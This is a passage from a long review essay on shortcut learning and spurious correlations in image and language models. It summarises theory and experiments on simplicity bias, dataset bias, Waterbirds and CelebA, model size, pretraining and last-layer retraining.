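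Width made no difference in that experiment, but the networks had only 100 to 300 units per layer. The number of examples stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a thousand times more data. The features were also artificial. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones, although a patch of green is probably simpler than the outline of a cow. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that Shah and colleagues' work lacked a general definition of a feature, and supplied one for networks with a single hidden layer.

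### Two skews in the data

Networks can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is just as simple, so simplicity isn't the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks they had designed to be as easy as possible. The core feature always predicted the label and needed only a straight decision boundary, while the spurious feature was sometimes wrong.

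A photograph of a cow or camel can be reduced to two numbers. The first is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and the second is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Every photograph is then one of four points at the corners of a square. A *max-margin classifier* draws the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, and simple classifiers approach this boundary if they train for long enough. With examples at all four corners, the boundary ignores the background, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. Real classifiers do use the background, so this simplified picture must leave something out.

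One thing it leaves out is that cows differ from each other. On two standard image collections, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate the classes by their core features as the number of examples grows, probably because a bigger collection includes more odd cases. Let A be the size of the weights needed to separate all the examples by core features alone, and let M be the size needed for only the minority, the cows on sand and camels on grass. M is much smaller than A because the minority has few members. The cheapest solution is therefore to let the background handle the majority and use small core weights for the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. They proved that the weight on the background lies between

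1 − 2√(M/A) and A/M − 1.

If M is a hundredth of A, the background's weight is at least 0.8. Moving an animal from grass to sand then changes its score by at least 1.6, which is enough to flip the prediction for any example the classifier got right by the minimum margin of 1. If M equals A, the background's weight is zero.

The effect of more data at the same mix depends on how A and M grow. If both grow as the same power of the number of examples, M/A depends only on the minority's share, and the shortcut is as strong with ten times as many photographs. If both level off once the collection covers nearly every kind of cow, M/A approaches 1 and the shortcut disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the growth but didn't explain it, so we can't tell from theory which outcome to expect for a large collection of photographs.

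The other skew comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it affects even the four corners. At the start, each update to a weight is roughly the average of the cue multiplied by the label. That average is 1 for the shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background, so the classifier begins by using both almost equally. Later updates could correct this, but they shrink as the classifier becomes more accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*, and proved that after training for a time t the background's influence relative to the shape's is at most a constant times

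ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t,

where p is how often the background is right. A lower bound also shrinks only as 1/ln t. To halve the influence, a developer has to square the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Collecting varied data until p falls from 95% to 60% lowers the upper bound about sevenfold.

To isolate the statistical skew in real networks, the researchers made one copy of each image in a set with the usual spurious mark and another with the opposite mark. They then duplicated the usual copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the position of any example, so they add no geometric skew. The networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the mark. In one version, duplication increased the set from 50,000 images to 455,000, all made from the same 5,000 originals, and the network trained on the larger set performed worse.

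When neither skew was present, the simple classifiers in these tasks didn't rely on the spurious feature at all. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that models can fail in other ways on harder tasks and with deeper networks.

A more recent analysis goes straight to the limit of unlimited data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, assumed that examples form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and worked out what the best linear network does. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight on resemblance to a cluster is

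πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose that m and v are both 1 and that each common cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each rare one 2.5%. The network then gives a common cluster about 13 times the weight of a rare one. If v is close to zero, the weights are nearly equal. The shortcut therefore persists because cows on grass vary among themselves, and collecting more of them doesn't make them vary less. The proof applies only to linear networks, but Lim and colleagues saw a similar preference in experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network.

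### A shortcut that training finds first

The best available proof about nonlinear networks is in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small batches of examples. Each input in the XOR model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the core feature is the combination of the two. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority of cases, whose share is λ. The remaining numbers are noise.

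The network has one hidden layer. Every batch consists of new examples, so the network can't get the exceptions right by memorizing them. An earlier proof showed that such a network learns XOR quickly when there is no shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows, then after about as many training steps as XOR would need by itself, the network gets nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong. The share of exceptions in each group shrinks toward zero as d grows. The result holds for any width from a small power of log d to a large power of d, so widening the network within that range doesn't prevent the failure. It also holds for any batch size above a minimum, so larger batches don't help the network learn the core feature in those steps either.

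At first, the shortcut and the core feature both grow in proportion to their current size, but the initial push toward the shortcut is larger by a factor of about √d. The shortcut soon dominates, and the network classifies the majority examples confidently. Confident, correct predictions produce very small updates, and nearly all the examples belong to the majority, so further training does little to strengthen the core feature.

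However, the theorem requires the minority to become vanishingly rare, and the outcome seems to differ if the minority fraction λ stays fixed. The shortcut then stops growing when the network's confidence in it reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). For a 5% minority that is 2.94, the same weight the best classifier gave the background in the cow example. The network still misclassifies the minority examples at that point, so they keep producing updates that strengthen the core feature.

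LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof of this only for a simplified model of a single neuron. In that model the core feature grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is about 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.014 for a minority of one in a thousand, so the rarer exceptions take roughly 20 times longer to have the same effect. In simulations with ten neurons, a large enough minority led the network to pick up XOR after about 500 steps. With 50 neurons and a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

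This is more encouraging for believers in scale than the paper's title suggests. Shah and colleagues' networks were also trained on data with exceptions in about 5% of cases, but they never learned the complex rule. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples and could memorize the exceptions one by one, after which the exceptions no longer produced updates. (Sagawa and colleagues used this kind of memorization to explain why larger models can rely more on shortcuts.) If that's right, the amount of data matters because it determines whether a network can eliminate its errors by memorizing the exceptions.

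Even in the favourable simulations, the network kept the shortcut. Its neurons divided into two groups, one that responded to XOR and one that still responded to the third number.

### When the data don't decide

Most of these results concern training data that contains some exceptions to the shortcut. Without exceptions, as with the stars and moons that always appeared in their own corners, a network that uses the core feature gets the same test score as one that uses the shortcut, and nothing in the data favours either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

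The paper's simplest example is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of b − 1/D, where b is the rate at which a patient infects others and D is how long the illness lasts. An infection rate of 0.3 a day with a ten-day illness gives the same early growth as 0.7 a day with a two-day illness. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population ill, and the second with less than 5%. More precise counts from the early weeks would not distinguish the two, but a separate study of how long patients stay ill would.

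D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real networks by training 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Each copy had evidently learned something different that the ordinary test didn't detect.

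They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images. These copies averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, and their standard deviation was 0.8 points, lower than the smaller network's. On images with reduced contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1% for the smaller network to 46.2% for the larger one, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Scale therefore improved average accuracy far more than the choice of seed could, but accuracy still depended partly on the seed. Because the larger copies shared their pretraining, the experiment probably understates how much they could have differed.

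The researchers found the same thing with a feature that, unlike pixelation, is spurious. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The resulting models had similar test scores but differed a good deal in how much they relied on the association between occupations and gender. A given design and dataset don't make such a shortcut inevitable, but a developer can't tell from the test score alone whether a particular model has it.

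Adding capacity alone makes underspecification worse, because a model with more parameters than training examples can fit all the examples in many ways. Whether a larger model does better then depends on which of those solutions training tends to find.

### What Branwen's argument needs

Branwen's conclusion follows if the core feature is the best predictor in the training data, exceptions to the shortcut are too numerous to memorize, and training continues until the model has learned from those exceptions. Addition, the main example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, meets all three conditions.

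Whether a network stops relying on grass to identify cows depends on the data. The core feature has to be visible in the photographs, or the background may be legitimately useful for prediction. A fixed share of exceptions, such as cows away from grass, may be enough if training keeps supplying new ones, as in the XOR simulations, but removing the shortcut takes longer when exceptions are rarer. The argument doesn't apply if there are no exceptions.

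*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Branwen, gives another reason for optimism. Large image datasets have a thousand or more categories and come from many photographers, so a shortcut that works for one category will rarely work for the others. This argument is strong for backgrounds, since grass can separate cows from camels but not from horses and sheep. It is weaker for a cue like texture, which helps with many categories at once.

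Branwen also assumes that a network has no separate module where a shortcut could survive while the rest of the network learns real pattern recognition. The division of neurons in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations is evidence against that assumption, though only from a very small network. A network may learn the core feature and still keep the shortcut, and the two can then conflict on an animal whose shape is hard to see.

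None of these results shows that increasing model size alone removes shortcuts. A larger network can help by detecting a core feature that a smaller one misses, and more data can help by making exceptions to the shortcut harder to memorize. Data diversity has the most direct effect because it changes how often the shortcut is right, a quantity that appears in nearly every formula above.

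## Cross-dataset tests of learned image features

We can work out in theory when a network should give up a shortcut, but not whether real photographs meet those conditions. One way to find out is to train a classifier on one collection of images and test it on another. A classifier that has learned the shape of a car should do about as well on both. The score will drop if the classifier instead relies on *dataset bias*, regularities that come from how people collected the images and don't hold elsewhere. Researchers ran this test on hand-designed features in 2011. By 2013, a year after a deep network won the ImageNet competition, researchers were running it on learned features too.

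### The test before deep learning

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained car classifiers on six popular image collections and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one, and about 5% here for a random ranking. The mean score was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Differences in difficulty between the collections can't explain the drop, because every collection counts equally in both means.

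The same paper introduced a game called Name That Dataset, in which a classifier identifies which of twelve collections an image came from. After training on 1,000 images from each, the best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added images. Cropping the images to the object didn't hide the source. A classifier shown only cars from five collections was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between collections. For example, one collection mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

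Torralba and Efros suggested four causes:

- **Selection bias:** people collect some kinds of scene more than others.
- **Capture bias:** photographers frame objects in similar ways. Nearly every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right.
- **Label bias:** people use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".
- **Negative set bias:** the images without the object don't represent the rest of the world.

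Negative set bias is the bias most closely connected to shortcuts. Boats are nearly always on water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water, unless its training data include plenty of images of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

Torralba and Efros also estimated that, for finding cars in the PASCAL VOC image collection, an example from another collection, LabelMe, was worth about a quarter of an example from PASCAL VOC itself. By their calculation, a modest improvement would take ten times the 1,250 PASCAL VOC examples available, or about 50,000 from LabelMe.

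They weren't sure whether to blame the data or the algorithms. People learn to see in limited surroundings and still cope elsewhere, so perhaps the features of the time were terrible. But if the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognize a family car from the side. On this view, better features could solve at most part of the problem.

### What DeCAF removed

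Much better features became available almost immediately. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a copy of the 2012 network on ImageNet and froze its parameters. They then described each new image by the activity of one of the network's last layers, a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. They wanted to know whether the features would undo the bias between image sources by capturing "real semantic information".

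Their test used Office, a dataset of Amazon product photographs, webcam pictures and digital SLR pictures of objects such as keyboards and laptops. They first judged the result by eye, using t-SNE, an algorithm that maps images so that those with similar features lie close together. With SURF, an older hand-designed feature, many pictures of scissors were scattered across the map, some next to chairs and mugs. With DeCAF, the scissors pictures formed one cluster, whichever camera took them. Donahue and colleagues concluded that DeCAF had "removed some of the domain bias" between the webcam and the SLR.

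A classifier trained on SLR pictures labelled 38.8% of webcam pictures correctly using SURF features and 91.5% using DeCAF features. Both sets of pictures were taken in an office, so they probably differed mainly in image quality. Going from Amazon's product photographs to webcam pictures is more like moving a cow from grass to sand, because the surroundings change as well. Here DeCAF raised accuracy from 11% to between 52% and 54%, but a classifier trained on a small number of webcam pictures reached 78%. The claim that DeCAF removed "some" bias was accurate, but it applied to the easier of the two shifts.

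### Whether deep networks had solved dataset bias

In *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models*, Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2013) asked directly whether training a deep network on a large dataset removes dataset bias. Five of the six researchers had also worked on DeCAF, so they were hardly hostile to deep learning. They concluded that such training "reduces, but does not remove" the bias.

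They kept the frozen ImageNet network and changed only the images used to train the final classifier, which had to tell apart 16 kinds of object found in both the Office and ImageNet datasets.

| Images used to train the classifier | Accuracy on the same source | Accuracy on webcam pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 320 from Amazon | 80.2% | 54.1% |
| About 20,000 from ImageNet | 74.5% | 59.2% |
| 16 from the webcam | (same as next column) | 65.0% |

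With ImageNet as the source, the gap between the two accuracies shrank from 26 points to 15, but about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the source's own images. Training on some 60 times as many images raised accuracy on webcam pictures by only 5 points. ImageNet is probably also more varied than Amazon's catalogue, so we can't attribute even this gain to the number of images alone. The network was the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how a larger one would have performed.

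The last row is the most informative because it shows that 16 pictures from the right source, one for each kind of object, worked better than 20,000 from ImageNet. The order reversed when Hoffman and colleagues used the network's final outputs as features instead of the layer before them, with ImageNet slightly ahead at 66.2% against 63.1%. With those features, combining the ImageNet images with the 16 webcam pictures gave 77.2%. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was "not large enough to cover all domains", but their figures suggest that its lack of the right kind of image mattered more than its size.

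### When the older features did better

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) wrote in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* that earlier work "seemed to imply" that learned features had solved, or would soon solve, the problem of moving between image collections. This is some evidence that researchers held such a belief, but it comes from people who then argued against it, and it concerns learned features rather than scale.

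Across twelve image collections, DeCAF made it easier to tell which collection an image came from than BOWsift did. BOWsift is a hand-designed method that counts how often each of 1,000 standard local patterns occurs in an image. DeCAF captured more information about both the objects in an image and the collection it came from.

DeCAF helped classifiers work on a new collection for some objects but not others. A classifier trained on one collection's toy cars scored about 25% average precision on real cars from another collection with BOWsift, and 91% with DeCAF. For a classifier trained on cows from the same toy collection, DeCAF raised the score on that collection from 30% to 90%, but the scores on the three other collections all stayed below 8%.

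In a few cases DeCAF was worse. With DeCAF, a cow classifier trained on SUN, a collection of scenes, improved from 36.3% to 40.1% on SUN itself but fell from 16.1% to 12.8% on PASCAL VOC. Each test had only 18 images of cows, so a difference of this size is weak evidence. A car classifier trained on PASCAL VOC and tested on SUN fell further, from 26.4% to 11.8%. But it also got much worse on PASCAL VOC, so dataset bias can't fully explain the fall.

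In another experiment, Tommasi and colleagues trained a DeCAF classifier to recognize cows using one image collection. It averaged 21% on three other collections. When they kept the new cows but took the images without cows from the original collection, the average rose to 57%. Much of the error therefore came from mistaking unfamiliar things for cows, rather than from missing unfamiliar cows. This is the negative set bias seen in the boat example, and they concluded that changing the features can't remove it.

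They also showed that the answer depends on how one measures bias. In a task with 40 kinds of object, a classifier trained on a collection called Caltech-256 scored 25% there and 12% elsewhere with BOWsift. With DeCAF it scored 73% and 38%. The relative drop shrank slightly, from 51.5% to 47.9%, but the gap grew from 13 points to 35. Tommasi and colleagues preferred a measure based on the gap,

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(self − others)/100)),

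where "self" is the score on the training collection and "others" is the average score elsewhere. It rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which they read as a more significant bias. Anyone who wanted to use the classifier on new images would still choose DeCAF, since 38% is three times 12%. The result fits the weak claim that better-trained networks cope better with new data. It goes against the middle claim, that the gap closes.

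Newer networks have kept improving on such tests. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, found that a recent network pretrained on 14 million images, then fine-tuned only on photographs, recognized objects in paintings better than older networks that used special methods to adapt to paintings. The gains were uneven. Pretraining on the 14 million images instead of ImageNet's usual 1.2 million raised one network's accuracy on paintings of birds by almost 20 points, but deeper networks did hardly any better than shallower ones on images from wildlife cameras at new locations.

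### Naming the source among billions of images

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, revived Name That Dataset with three much larger collections: YFCC, with 100 million images from Flickr; CC, with 12 million from across the internet; and DataComp, with a billion from a web crawl. Researchers use these collections for pretraining and had hoped that their size and variety would make them less biased. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

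The network did more than memorize images. When Liu and He randomly divided one collection into three parts, a network could learn which part each training image belonged to, but on new images it did no better than guessing. Accuracy at telling the real datasets apart rose with more training images and larger models, although a network with only 7,000 parameters already reached 72.4%. Liu and He point out that progress in building models can work against progress in building datasets, because a more capable model is better at exploiting whatever bias remains.

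However, a network that can name an image's source when trained to do so won't necessarily use the source to recognize a cow. Liu and He's other experiment comes closer to testing this. They trained a network without labels on each of six collections and measured its loss on all six. On each collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. Training on a mixture of all six gave the lowest average loss, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single collection. The mixture contained the same total number of images, so the improvement came from the diversity of the data rather than the amount.

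Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the 84.7% is poor evidence about what the images show. The collections store images at different resolutions, and resizing them to the same 224 × 224 pixels leaves faint traces of the original size. To test whether networks use these traces, they generated meaningless textures. When the textures were 100 pixels square, a common size in DataComp, three networks classified 75% to 83% of them as DataComp. At 640 pixels, the networks' most frequent answer was CC, where that size is common.

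They also shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the source with 88% to 89% accuracy, better than networks trained on the images themselves. When they instead added a step that shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Liu and He had tried blurring, noise and lower resolution and concluded that low-level traces weren't mainly responsible, but these experiments show that their conclusion was too broad.

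Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and claim that the collections differ little in content. They sorted images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and the clusters matched the sources for only 47% of images. This is weaker evidence because clustering finds the most prominent divisions among images, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and these may not match the collections even if the collections differ a lot.

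Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) ran a stronger test of content in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They had a model write a one-sentence caption for every image and trained a classifier on the captions alone. It identified the source correctly 63.8% of the time, though captions are unlikely to carry traces of resizing. Among the differences in content, YFCC had more outdoor scenes and DataComp had more digital graphics. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, in that the collections differ in content and resizing traces make them even easier to tell apart.

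Traces of this kind can also affect object recognition. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and found that many of them record how an image was compressed or resized, and some information about the camera. The researchers then labelled test images by finding the most similar labelled examples. These traces could improve accuracy when a test image shared its compression or resizing with examples from the right category, and reduce it when the image shared them with examples from the wrong ones. The arrangement was artificial, but it shows that a difference people can barely see can act as a spurious feature. Networks trained on images with text, as CLIP was, were the most sensitive, despite their large training sets. Ramos and colleagues suspect that this is because developers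 alter the images very little when pretraining these networks.

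## Controlled experiments on model size

To measure how size alone affects a shortcut, researchers need to know the shortcut in advance and change only the network. Comparisons between image collections can't isolate the effect of size because the collections differ in many ways at once. Most experiments on size have therefore used Waterbirds and CelebA, which record both the label and the spurious feature for every image. Larger networks did much worse on the rare groups in one well-known experiment and better in several others, mostly because the researchers trained the networks differently.

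### The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

The groups in Waterbirds combine the type of bird with its background, and those in CelebA combine hair colour with gender, the spurious feature. The Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, whereas the CelebA photographs are unaltered.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
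| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 1% |

A rule based only on the background correctly labels 95% of the Waterbirds training images. The equivalent rule for CelebA, that women are blond and men aren't, is right only 55% of the time, because most of the women aren't blond either. But about one woman in four is blond, compared with one man in fifty, so using gender improves a network's accuracy when the hair colour is unclear. In those cases, even the best possible classifier would use the spurious feature on CelebA, whereas on Waterbirds the bird should be enough.

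### When larger networks did worse

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested a common remedy for shortcuts, giving extra weight to rare groups, on models of different sizes. They divided each image's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups had equal influence on training. A waterbird on land, for example, counted about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

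One experiment on CelebA varied the width of a small image network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network mislabelled 25.6% of new images in the group where it did worst. Networks large enough to fit every training image had a lower average error, but their error in the worst group rose above 60%.

The Waterbirds experiment varied only the size of the final classifier. A fixed, pretrained network turned each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of those features. With 90 combinations, the classifier had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Among the classifiers that fitted every training image, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Because the image network stayed fixed, these results don't show what happens when that network grows.

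Sagawa and colleagues explain both results by memorization. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, and their extra weight makes errors on them add heavily to the training loss, so the model has to learn a rule that works for all four groups. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize the rest. It could instead use the core feature and memorize the examples that feature gets wrong, but training tends to produce the solution that requires less memorizing.

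Each simulation used 3,000 examples, and in the basic version 300 of them were exceptions to the shortcut. The core feature was noisy, so a rule based on it alone would be wrong on about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480. A model that used the shortcut had only 300 examples to memorize. If half of the examples were exceptions, the shortcut would leave 1,500, and using the core feature would require less memorization. The results fit this explanation. With 10% exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. With equal groups, the large models did better than all the small ones.

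The extra weight stops helping once a model fits every training example, because multiplying a near-zero error by 62 still gives a tiny one. For linear classifiers, Sagawa and colleagues showed that training with and without the weights leads to the same max-margin classifier if a perfect fit is possible. They also proved that, for certain data in which at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, a large enough linear model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a small one can get less than a quarter wrong.

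*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern of memorization in later experiments. Classifiers often labelled every exception in the training data correctly, yet several scored below 10% in their worst group on new data. The drop was especially steep when the spurious feature was simple, such as a watermark on a face.

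### What the result doesn't cover

In this experiment, larger networks relied more on shortcuts only when they were trained with extra weight on the minority groups, though people sometimes cite it as proof that larger networks do so in general. The added size made this remedy ineffective. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models in the ordinary way, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

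A strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents a model from fitting every example, restored much of the remedy's benefit. With that penalty, larger models did better on Waterbirds over the range tested, though on CelebA a small network still did best.

Another remedy reversed the effect of size. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On these balanced subsets, larger models had lower average and worst-group error. A large network trained on some 5,500 balanced CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all 162,770 images with extra weight on the smaller groups. Its average error of 11.1% was also slightly lower than the 11.3% of the best small network. Discarding nearly all the data helped because it removed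 the correlation, but developers can do this only if they know which group each image belongs to.

### When larger networks did better

Developers usually don't have group labels, so ordinary training is more common. Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the depth and width of several kinds of network under ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). Some networks started from random weights and others from pretrained weights.

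Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, size helped on Waterbirds, where a 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. It made no clear difference on CelebA, either for detecting blond hair or for detecting lipstick, where the spurious feature was earrings. For networks that started from random values, size made no difference on any of the image tasks. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models to developers who don't know the groups, but methods that use group labels generally still did much better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 39.5% with their ordinary training and 84.6% with one of these methods.

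These findings are compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiment, which also found no harm from size under ordinary training. The new finding is that size can help after pretraining. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) varied size and pretraining data together. They compared convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use information from all the patches to process each one. They fine-tuned all the models on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.

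| Network | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy after pretraining on 1.3 million images | After pretraining on 12.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

After pretraining on more data, larger models did better among both convolutional networks and transformers, and the largest transformer scored 17.6 points higher than the smallest. After pretraining on less data, performance did not improve steadily with size, and the largest convolutional network did worse than the smaller ones. More pretraining data helped models of every size, by as much as 45 points for the largest transformer. The developers also altered the images differently in the transformers'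 larger and smaller pretraining, so the amount of data may not explain all of that gain.

The best transformer classified 96.8% of test images correctly on average, and its accuracy on the worst group was only 7.5 points lower. Ghosal and colleagues also pasted the same bird onto both land and water. When this network labelled a bird correctly on one background, it gave the same answer on the other 93.9% of the time, so its use of the background had become much weaker but hadn't disappeared. Performance still depended on exceptions in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed 90% of the 56 waterbirds on land, a convolutional network's performance fell almost to chance, while a transformer's declined more gradually.

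The transformer design seems to matter less than this comparison suggests. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with a newer convolutional network that also had large-scale pretraining. They found no general difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

They also pointed out a problem with using Waterbirds to study pretraining. The larger version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as categories, so a network pretrained on it has already been trained to recognize the core feature. One such network reached 94% accuracy on its worst group when the researchers trained only its final layer on balanced data, leaving its features unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole network first raised the figure only to 94.3%. The large gains in the table may therefore come from pretraining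 on the same bird species, rather than from a general tendency of well-trained networks to rely less on shortcuts.

Results on CelebA support this suspicion, since ImageNet has no category for blond hair. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on the blond-hair task. The best worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was 51%, from a 101-layer network pretrained on the smaller ImageNet. Much stronger networks had higher average accuracy but did no better in the worst group. Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy on CelebA did rise with transformer size, from 88.6% to 94.1%. But their task was to identify grey hair, and about 20% of the grey-haired people were women, so the network had many more exceptions to learn from.

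### Core features that networks learn but underuse

A network with poor worst-group accuracy may have failed to learn the core feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence for the second explanation. They fine-tuned networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, then tested them on birds against natural backgrounds and against plain grey.

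| How often the training background matched the bird | Worst-group accuracy on natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception to the usual pairing of bird and background could recognize the birds when shown them alone. On natural images, however, it relied more on the background than on the bird.

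The last layer of such a network multiplies each learned feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed to fix only those weights:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small set of images that the network hasn't trained on, with the same number from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on that set.

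This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as good as methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset, as expected, because the spurious feature helps on data with the usual mix of groups. The smallest group in the held-out Waterbirds data has only 133 images, so the correction takes very little data compared with pretraining.

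The finding also affects how the work on simplicity bias should be read. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments in which a digit sat above a photograph or another simple image. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on it alone, but in some cases a new last layer could still recover the core feature from the network's earlier layers. It failed when the core feature was much harder to learn, as with cars and trucks, but if the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training images, the new layer recovered even these with nearly the accuracy of a network trained without digits.

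Retraining the last layer only partly corrected image networks' tendency to classify by texture rather than shape. Training a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

Izmailov and colleagues also used last-layer retraining to separate the features a network has learned from how it uses them. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and a method that minimizes the worst group's loss gave 90.6%. After the last layer was retrained, the figures were 91.1% and 90%, which suggests that the second method had mainly improved the last layer's weights. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. On CelebA, the best network reached 92.2% after retraining, although none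 had exceeded 51% before it.

Larger, better-pretrained networks tend to represent the core feature more clearly, but the proportions in the final training data still strongly influence how much they use it. On Waterbirds, a clearer core feature was often enough to outweigh the background, but on CelebA the networks also needed balanced data.

### Learning rate as a hidden variable

Comparisons of model size usually hold other training settings fixed, which may be less fair than it sounds. One of these settings is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher rates reduced reliance on shortcuts for many networks and datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds, up to the point where training broke down.

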